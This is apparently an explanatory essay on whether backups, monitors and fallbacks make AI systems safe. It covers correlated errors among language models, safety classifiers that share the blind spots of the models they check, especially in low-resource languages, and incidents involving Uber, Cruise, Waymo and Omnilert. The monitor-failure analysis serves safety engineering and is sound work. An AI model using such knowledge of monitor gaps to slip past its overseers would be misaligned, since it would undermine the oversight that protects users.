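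Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a software-engineering blog post, gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the programs had failed independently.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found at that stage involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. The researchers suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people tend to make similar mistakes on those parts.

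Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the experiment was small, that students had written the programs casually, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a UCLA study in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and had not tested whether programs failed on the same inputs. Programs with different faults can also fail on the same inputs. They added that a NASA experiment with 20 programs, written by a method close to the one UCLA recommended, had also found that failures were not independent. From their own experiment, they concluded only that independence did not hold for the problem they tested, so predictions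 that assume it may be too optimistic.

Voting also reduced failures. In their figures, a single program failed about 700 times per million cases on average, and a group of three failed about 40 times. The published failure counts imply that a group of three would have failed about once per million cases if the failures had been independent. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

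*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle enclosing three points, but they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

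Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one bad program produced more than half of all the failures, and two good programs can easily outvote it. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so the drop from 387 to 131 overstates how much voting helps a typical program.

Trained models have a similar problem because their training data replace much of the specification. Models trained on similar data may share the same gaps, which can make them fail on the same inputs.

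Proving that backups are independent enough is also very hard. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. For critical systems on airliners, the usual target is at most one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running one system.

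### How often language models share errors

Language models from different companies may be unreliable backups for one another, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second comparison, of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

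Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even when they came from different companies. Their errors are more alike, so a vote is less likely to correct them. But more accurate models also make fewer errors, so they do not necessarily make more errors together in total.

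Part of this agreement may come from the questions. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer will appear to share an error. Some questions also have one especially plausible wrong option that both models may choose. Those shared errors are real, and the backup fails along with the main model.

How researchers measure shared error also matters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro takes as evidence that the models work almost like a single forecaster. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so every model's error includes the same outcome.

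For example, suppose two forecasters choose their probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the questions resolve to yes. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.04. The correlation between the two forecasters' errors is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

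### Whether a vote beats the best model

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting among 15 models on a benchmark of 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

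The vote did beat the average model, which scored about 75%. If 15 models of that accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right on about 98% of questions. The vote fell short of the best model partly because weaker models can outvote it, but this would have mattered much less if the models' errors had been independent.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues describe the group as knowing the answer without any way to pick it out. That may overstate the group's ability, because with 15 models and four options per question, some right answers will be lucky guesses. Only one model correctly answered one of the hardest questions, about a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. A gap like this affects every model whose training ended before the ruling.

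*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that multiple-choice tests can hide failures that models share. Several models answered the same 79 science questions with and without a list of options. There were 10 questions that every model got wrong without the options, and practically none that every model got wrong with them.

Chen also compared 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong. If every model is wrong on a share β of the questions, a system that picks one of their answers cannot be right on more than 1 − β of them. This limit applies whether the system takes a vote, sends each question to a suitable specialist, or asks a stronger model when a weaker one is unsure. In Chen's comparison the limit was 94.8%, and the best single model scored 83.6%.

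Engineers often judge a group of models by the average correlation between pairs. But pairs alone cannot reveal how often three or more models fail together. Consider three models, A, B and C, and two possible sets of results on four questions:

| Question | Wrong in the first set | Wrong in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

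In both sets, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so every pairwise statistic is the same. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first set and on none in the second. On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that all the AI models would fail together on 2.3% of them, less than half the true figure. Chen therefore recommends counting joint failures directly on questions with known answers. This requires many questions, since even 17 joint failures in 330 questions leave a 95% range of 3.0% to 8.1%.

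Another way to describe the problem is to estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth. If n models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the number is roughly:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. As a panel, the models were right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

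A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping data. Together, they were worth about 2.6 independent votes but did better than any single combination. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between combinations from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families, so changing the model reduced the correlation more than changing the prompt did.

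### Does choosing a different model family help?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate two reasons why models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For instance, if each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept the same 4% by chance and another 5.8% because of correlation, for a total of 9.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces the total to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

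Their results follow a similar pattern. They tested 15 models on five sets of claims, using small classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Using a second model from another company therefore doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors, especially if it is less accurate than one from the same company.

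Using different models can help when they are similarly accurate. Chen found that three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points on one set of hard questions. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### Monitors that inherit the model's gap

A monitor is also a kind of backup, and it can share the model's gap in at least three ways.

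A backup model can fail on the same inputs as the main model, because both may have learned from the same data. Many online services use a safety classifier, a model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents one, warns that such a classifier can score well in English and much worse in other languages, because its training never tested the boundary between safe and unsafe in those languages. If the main model has also seen little of a language, the classifier is weakest where the main model most needs protection.

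A monitor may also share a base model with the system it checks, since developers often make safety classifiers by fine-tuning an existing language model. If the base model represents two phrases in nearly the same way, a monitor built on it may struggle to tell them apart too. Kim and colleagues found in the larger of their two comparisons that sharing an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, after controlling for company, size and accuracy.

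The third route is through the labels. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, built training and test data for safety classifiers in 13 language settings. Five language models labelled each example, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. A mistake that four of the models share then becomes a "correct" label. A classifier trained on it will learn the mistake, and a test set labelled the same way will count it as correct. Human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average. Some of the disagreements reflect differing views about what is safe, but many could be labelling errors.

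*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) measured how often two safety classifiers agreed with human labels on answers to 50 harmful prompts in each language:

| Language | Qwen Guard | Gemma Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100% | 88% |
| Bengali | 86% | 80% |
| Telugu | 86% | 76% |
| Swahili | 70% | 64% |

Both did best in Korean and worst in Swahili, which is much less common in training data. The samples are small, so the 70% for Swahili is compatible with a true figure from about 56% to 81%. The annotators read answers in the other languages after machine translation into Korean, and translation errors may have widened the gap between those languages and Korean.

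A service might run both classifiers, hoping that one catches what the other misses. In Swahili, they were wrong on 30% and 36% of the answers. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 11%. If they overlapped as much as possible, both would be wrong on 30%, and the second classifier would catch nothing that the first had missed. The service can't tell from the published accuracies which case is closer to the truth, so it would have to count the answers that both get wrong.

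### Backups that fail for other reasons

Supporters of redundancy can reply that these experiments mostly combine similar systems. Language models learn from much of the same text, and the students all worked from one specification. A backup that uses a different sensor, a physical calculation or an outside record should share fewer causes of failure with the main model. The Simplex architecture takes this approach, with a simple, verified controller as the backup.

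Weather forecasting offers some support for using a different kind of model as a backup. A physics-based model calculates the movement of air from equations, so deleting strong storms from an AI model's training records would not create the same gap in the physics-based model. Conventional models also have a better record than AI models on typhoons that turn suddenly. That is a good reason to run both, but it does not show how often both miss the same storm.

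The F-16's ground-collision system likewise needs no trained model, but its record does not provide a rate of joint failure with one.

Models that use different sensors can still fail together. Suppose a car has one neural network for its camera and another for its laser scanner, and engineers trained both on recordings from the same drives. If none of those drives passed an overturned lorry, neither network has trained on one. A simple distance check on the laser readings avoids this gap because it needs no examples of lorries. But heavy rain could still affect both sensors, and an error in the car's estimate of its own speed could cause errors in everything that relies on it.

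Knight and Leveson recommend learning from hardware designers, who do not rely on chance to make components different. One aircraft crashed because the same vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Designers now look for such common causes and change the design to remove them. For an AI system, this would mean checking where each component's training data, labels, base model and sensor readings came from.

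### Disagreement as an alarm

Majority voting loses some of the benefit of a different kind of backup. In the earlier example, three models all fail on the same 3% of inputs. Replacing one with a different kind of sensor that is right on half of those inputs leaves the majority wrong about as often as before, because the other two models still outvote it. If the system instead acts only when all three agree, undetected errors fall from about 3% of inputs to about 1.5%.

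Requiring models to agree also causes more interruptions. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. If a legal service used the best model's answer only when the other 14 agreed with it, the service would stop at least 24 of that model's 29 errors but would also hold back 181 of its right answers. In the terms used for other monitors, the safety gain is at least 7.9% of all questions, the residual hazard is at most 1.6%, and the availability cost is about 59%. A smaller panel would reject fewer answers but would probably miss more errors.

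*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes developers who were using language models to translate software and whose checks had accepted a faulty translation. They discovered the fault when a second model, which they were trying out to save money, produced a different translation. The paper treats disagreement between models as a strong reason to look closer, and agreement as only weak evidence that an answer is right.

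*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes measuring how low a probability the second model assigns to the first model's answer, so the second model does not have to write its own. This needs no labelled errors and can reveal a mistake the first model makes with high confidence, provided the second does not share it.

Agreement between models is still a poor guarantee that they are right. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the panel overall. Disagreement therefore identified many of the doubtful items, but about one unanimous verdict in 11 was wrong. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement with a second model exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

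A low rate of disagreement between models can be a bad sign, because models that share errors disagree less often. Three models with independent 5% error rates disagree on about 14% of inputs. If 3 of those 5 percentage points are errors that all three make on the same inputs, they disagree on only 6%. However, the share of inputs on which all three make the same error rises from about 0.01% to 3%. An operator who monitored only the disagreement rate would think the second system was safer.

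Engineers used disagreement between programs as an alarm well before current AI. Knight and Leveson describe the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two different programs run on separate processors. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnects, and the crew can still fly and land the aircraft using backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Both systems had a safe response to disagreement, so they didn't need to determine which program was right.

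## Is there a safe fallback, and can people take over?

A railway can respond to a fault by turning the signals red because a stationary train is usually safe. Similarly, a monitor for an AI system helps only if there is a safer alternative to the model's output that can take effect in time. The time available varies greatly between services.

| Service | Time available | Possible fallback | Cost of the fallback |
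|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decision | Days | Pass the application to a person | Delay |
| Hospital scan | Minutes to days | Add the scan to a radiologist's queue | Longer waits for other patients |
| Online chatbot | Seconds | Decline to answer | The user gets no help |
| Driverless car in a city | Seconds | Slow down, stop or pull over | Blocked traffic, or a collision from behind |
| Aircraft about to land | Seconds | Climb away and try again | Extra fuel, and a second attempt with the same model |

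When a system must act at once, the available time has to cover every step:

detection + switching + human response + manoeuvre ≤ time available

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 100 metres ahead. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 50 metres, so the car must start braking within the next 50 metres, or 2.5 seconds. If the monitor takes half a second to confirm the problem and a tenth of a second to hand over control, a person has 1.9 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking. An automatic fallback saves most of those 1.9 seconds, but it has to choose the right action without a person's judgement.

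### Ninety real alarms among ten thousand

Engineers can make a monitor detect errors sooner by having it react to weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. Suppose a service makes one million decisions, 100 of which are dangerous errors, and its monitor catches 90% of those errors but wrongly flags 1% of the other decisions. The monitor would raise 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

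In general, if a share q of decisions are dangerous errors, and the monitor flags a share d of those and a share f of the rest:

share of alarms that are real = qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

When errors are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the catch rate. Catching all 100 errors would add only ten real alarms to the roughly 10,000 that staff already have to check.

| Other decisions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Review time at one minute each |
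|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 18 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 3 hours |

In the first row, a 1% loss of availability means that almost all the alarms reviewers see are false. People in these conditions tend to respond more slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. In a 1995 experiment by the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If reviewers dismiss half of the real alarms along with the false ones, a monitor that catches 90% of errors prevents only 45% of them.

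People also struggle to supervise automation that rarely requires intervention. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly, and to handle the hardest cases with little recent practice. Safety investigators use the term "automation complacency" for the tendency to stop paying close attention to a system that usually works.

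### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

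| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
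| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. This gap was in the design and not necessarily in the training data, but it had much the same effect, because the system encountered a kind of case that its developers had left out.

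The car had time to fall back on gentle braking. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and travelling at 45 miles per hour. Steady braking at about 2.7 m/s² from that point would have stopped it before it reached her. The constantly changing classification was a sign of trouble, but the system did not slow the car in response.

The system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, stopping in time required harder braking than the 7 m/s² the system allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. During that second, the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres, and the operator received no alert. When the delay ended, the system sounded an alert and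 planned a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Uber had also turned off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

This left the operator as the main safeguard. Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, but she was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact, started steering 0.02 seconds before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had not done enough to counter. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

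After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when it cannot avoid a collision. Uber also made Volvo's safety features available during automated driving.

### A pull-over that injured a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

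Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the cause. Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) reports that Exponent found the system had failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified the part of the car that hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors or the vehicle's maintenance. Exponent also said that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

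Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many minor collisions, because another vehicle may hit a car that stays in a traffic lane, but it is safe only if nobody is under or beside the car. The car chose its fallback using information from the same perception system that had lost track of the woman, so the perception failure also affected that choice. In its recall notice, quoted by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise acknowledged that its cars might try to pull over when they should stay still, for instance after hitting someone close to the ground ahead of them. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

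Stopping the car more readily would not have been enough to prevent this injury. The car had to stay where it was.

### When many cars ask for help at once

A car that stays put can cause other problems, particularly if hundreds do so at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city.

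The robotaxi company Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat them as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that a choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the street for answers.

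Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. By February 2026, it had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The staff answer questions from the cars but do not drive them or monitor them continuously.

A staff of that size can be adequate on an ordinary day but much too small in an emergency. Waymo had 829 cars operating in the outage area. If each car sent one request an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, about seven people could handle the work. If all 829 cars sent a request at the same moment, 70 people would need six minutes to answer them, even if no other city needed help.

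*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives Waymo's figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually continued without anyone having to retrieve it. Some later accounts, including a hearing summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), mention more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that was the number of stops.

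Some of the requests may have been unnecessary. In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo (2026) notes that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be sure that the car needed the remote help it received. Like a false alarm, an unnecessary request uses up staff time that another car may need.

The delays affected emergency services too. SFMTA reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Suspending a service does not immediately remove its cars from the road. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

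The city cautions that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety researcher, told Fortune that the stoppages were a failure of operational management, not software. The cars did cross thousands of dark signals, which supports his view. The software already had a response to this situation, but it relied on people who could not help every car at once.

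### When the remote adviser is wrong

Remote staff can also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. No crash occurred. This account, from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary.

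In this case the automatic fallback was right, and asking a person led the car to abandon it. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies Markey's staff questioned gave similar assurances, and it cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt them. A car can reject a wrong answer only if it has other good evidence, but it usually asks for help because its own evidence is unclear.

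A slow connection makes this harder because the agent may be looking at an old picture. The companies that disclosed their one-way delays reported averages of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Several said their cars often pull over when the connection is lost or slow, which helps only if a car can do so safely without remote advice.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In Baltimore County, Maryland, human reviewers gave the right answer and the police still came. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns and sends possible matches to trained staff. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), events at Kenwood High School on 20 October 2025 unfolded as follows:

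- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sent an alert about a student, who was in fact holding a snack packet.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first police officer arrived.

Officers drew their guns on the student, who was waiting for a ride home after football practice. WMAR, a local television station, reports that several officers then studied the alert image and decided the object in it looked more like a bag than a weapon.

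According to the Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that fifteen people had received the alert, including ten from the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general also found that a person zooming in on a phone could overlook the separate text message that cancelled the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

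The reviewers could cancel the alert, but canceling it did not remove it from other people's phones or stop them from acting on it. The school district had sent those people the alert only for information, but in practice any of them could start a police response.

Omnilert had sent the district thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required police. With so many false alarms, even rare mistakes in handling them will eventually cause an incident. If staff cancel 5,000 alerts and one in 1,000 still leads to a call to the police, officers will respond to five false reports of a gun.

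The district could reduce the number by making the software less sensitive, but the software would then probably miss more guns. The same product failed to detect a real gun at a school in Nashville in January 2025, according to Parker and Pryce in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*.

### Evidence that stopping and escalating help

Supporters of these fallbacks can reply that people hear about the failures but seldom about the harm that a stop or a review prevented. In the San Francisco power cut, nearly all the long stops ended without manual retrieval. Waymo said its cars crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). In Baltimore County, reviewers kept the great majority of false alerts from reaching the police, and even in the Kenwood case they judged the alert correctly within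 two minutes.

Staying still after a collision can also work as intended. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked, hit a student and stopped almost immediately. The student reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to the NTSB's preliminary account (2026).

Stopping plausibly prevents harm more often than it causes it, especially at city speeds. But these figures do not measure how much harm it prevents, because nobody knows what the cars would have done without the fallback. Waymo told San Francisco officials that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the city. That figure covers the whole driving system, so it does not isolate the effect of stopping or asking for help. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's staff how often remote workers intervene, which makes it even harder for outsiders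 to estimate that effect.

### Designing and testing the fallback

A company can get better evidence by testing its fallbacks on the same unfamiliar cases it uses to test its monitors. Many monitor tests end when the alarm goes off and count the case as a success. In the Cruise crash, the car made its worst decision after it had detected a collision. A fuller test would continue until the car had stopped and everyone around it was safe. It would include people lying on the ground, false readings of the point of impact, and errors in the car's estimate of its position.

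Companies also need to plan for many requests at once. The head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre told Axios (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025) that the San Francisco outage was "not an edge case", since California often loses power. Koopman recommended disaster drills with city officials. San Francisco has asked state regulators to require emergency plans and exercises that become more demanding as a fleet grows. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

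Adding staff solves only part of the problem. After the outage, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively. One message to the fleet can then replace hundreds of separate requests, though a wrong message would affect every car that received it. Remote staff may also need to coordinate several cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. This is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

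When people review alerts, a cancellation should be at least as visible as the original warning. Maryland's inspector general recommended that Baltimore County reconsider how many people receive alerts and have all recipients use the Omnilert app, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format.

The right fallback also depends on the situation. Suppose a car has just hit something, and staying in its lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious second crash. If pulling over is safe except that it would seriously injure anyone trapped underneath, the car should move only if the chance of a trapped person is below 1 in 1,000. A perception system that has just misread a collision is not reliable enough to establish that, so the car should stay still until a separate sensor or a person has checked. On a fast motorway at night, where pedestrians are rare and the chance of a second crash might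 be 1 in 20, the same calculation could favour moving to the hard shoulder.

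## Are gaps found and repaired faster than new ones appear?

A safe fallback limits the harm from one bad case, but the same gap will cause more bad cases until someone repairs it. New gaps also keep appearing, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner or a road crew lays out its cones in an unusual way. If gaps appear and close at steady rates, queueing theory gives a simple formula, known as Little's law, for how many are open at once:

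open gaps = new gaps per month × average months from appearance to repair

A service that gains four gaps a month and takes six months to repair each one has about 24 open at any time. Operators cannot measure these quantities directly because they cannot count undiscovered gaps.

Finding a gap can take up most of the time before it is repaired. Suppose a gap causes an error on one trip in 100,000, passengers report 1% of such errors, and engineers investigate after three reports. The service will make about 300 errors over 30 million trips before anyone investigates. At 500,000 trips a week, that takes more than a year. If the cars recorded every such error automatically, they would record three in about four days.

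### Testing whether the data have changed

Operators therefore monitor the whole service as well as individual cases. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications on the subject and describes several kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as an older group of patients. Label drift is a change in the mix of answers, such as a rise in the share of scans labelled as cancer. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, so that the same record now calls for a different answer.

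One common test for data drift is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value of a measurement, engineers compare the share of training cases at or below that value with the share of live cases. The largest difference is D. If both samples contain n independent cases, the test raises an alarm at the usual 5% level when:

D > 1.36 √(2/n)

With 1,000 cases in each sample, the test's threshold for detecting a change is about 6 percentage points. If 40% of the training patients were under 50 but only 30% of the live patients are, the test will detect the change. With a million cases in each sample, the threshold falls to about 0.2 points, so a large service will get alarms for changes too small to matter.

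Repeated testing causes false alarms too. An operator that tests 100 measurements a day at the 5% level will get about five false alarms a day even if nothing changes. A stricter level of 0.05% reduces this to one every 20 days but makes real changes harder to detect.

Engineers can run the same tests on the model's outputs. If a fraud model normally blocks 3% of payments and starts blocking 9%, something has probably changed. The model could be catching a wave of fraud, or wrongly blocking payments from a new kind of honest customer.

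Naveed and colleagues note that operators often track drift in inputs or outputs instead of measuring performance, because the correct answers are not available while the system runs. But drift can be a poor guide to performance. In Lee's supply-chain experiment, drift tests flagged all eight tasks, including one that had lost almost no reliability. Such tests can also miss errors, because concept drift can make a model wrong without changing its inputs or outputs.

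### Waiting for the correct answers

The most direct check is to compare the model's answers with the correct ones once those are known. A bank may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults. If a hospital's model handles 1,000 cases a day and diagnoses take 90 days to confirm, it will handle 90,000 cases before the hospital can confirm the first error caused by a new gap.

Operators never learn whether some predictions were correct. A bank, for example, does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. When a hospital treats a patient because of an alarm, the treatment may prevent the illness and make a correct alarm look false.

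Operators can also underestimate errors if they check only the cases that a monitor flags. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of 10,000 cases, and staff find 100 errors among them. Staff also check a random sample of 190 of the other 9,500 cases, or one in 50, and find four errors. That suggests about 200 errors among the unflagged cases and 300 in all, an error rate of 3%. Without the random sample, the operator would have counted only 100 errors, a third of the estimated total.

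The estimate is rough because four errors in such a sample are compatible with a true overall error rate between about 1.5% and 6%. A larger sample would narrow the range, but someone would have to establish the right answer for every case in it.

### How a failing group disappears in the average

Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of cases, and its error rate then rises to 30% in a group that makes up 2% of traffic. The overall error rate becomes:

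0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 30% = 5.5%

The group's error rate has increased sixfold, but the overall rate has risen by only half a percentage point. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, an operator would need about 12,000 randomly chosen cases with known answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the overall rise. To have the same chance of detecting the rise within the group, the operator would need about 14 cases from the group, which is about how many a random sample of 700 would contain.

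Audits by subgroup are therefore far more sensitive, provided the operator knows which group to examine and records who belongs to it. But auditing every combination of age, sex, scanner and diagnosis produces many tiny groups. Two errors among 30 cases are compatible with a true error rate from 1% to 22%. Testing 200 groups at the 5% level would also produce about ten false alarms.

These audits seem to get less attention than checks of overall performance. Naveed and colleagues found that researchers and companies had studied drift and performance much more than the responsible use of models, which includes fairness between groups, and had built more mature tools for drift and performance.

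### Estimating accuracy without labels

If correct answers are slow or expensive, an operator can try to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed a simple method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled cases that it did not train on. Suppose it is 8%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 8% of those cases fall below.
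3. Measure the share of live cases below the same threshold. If it is 15%, estimate the live accuracy at 85%.

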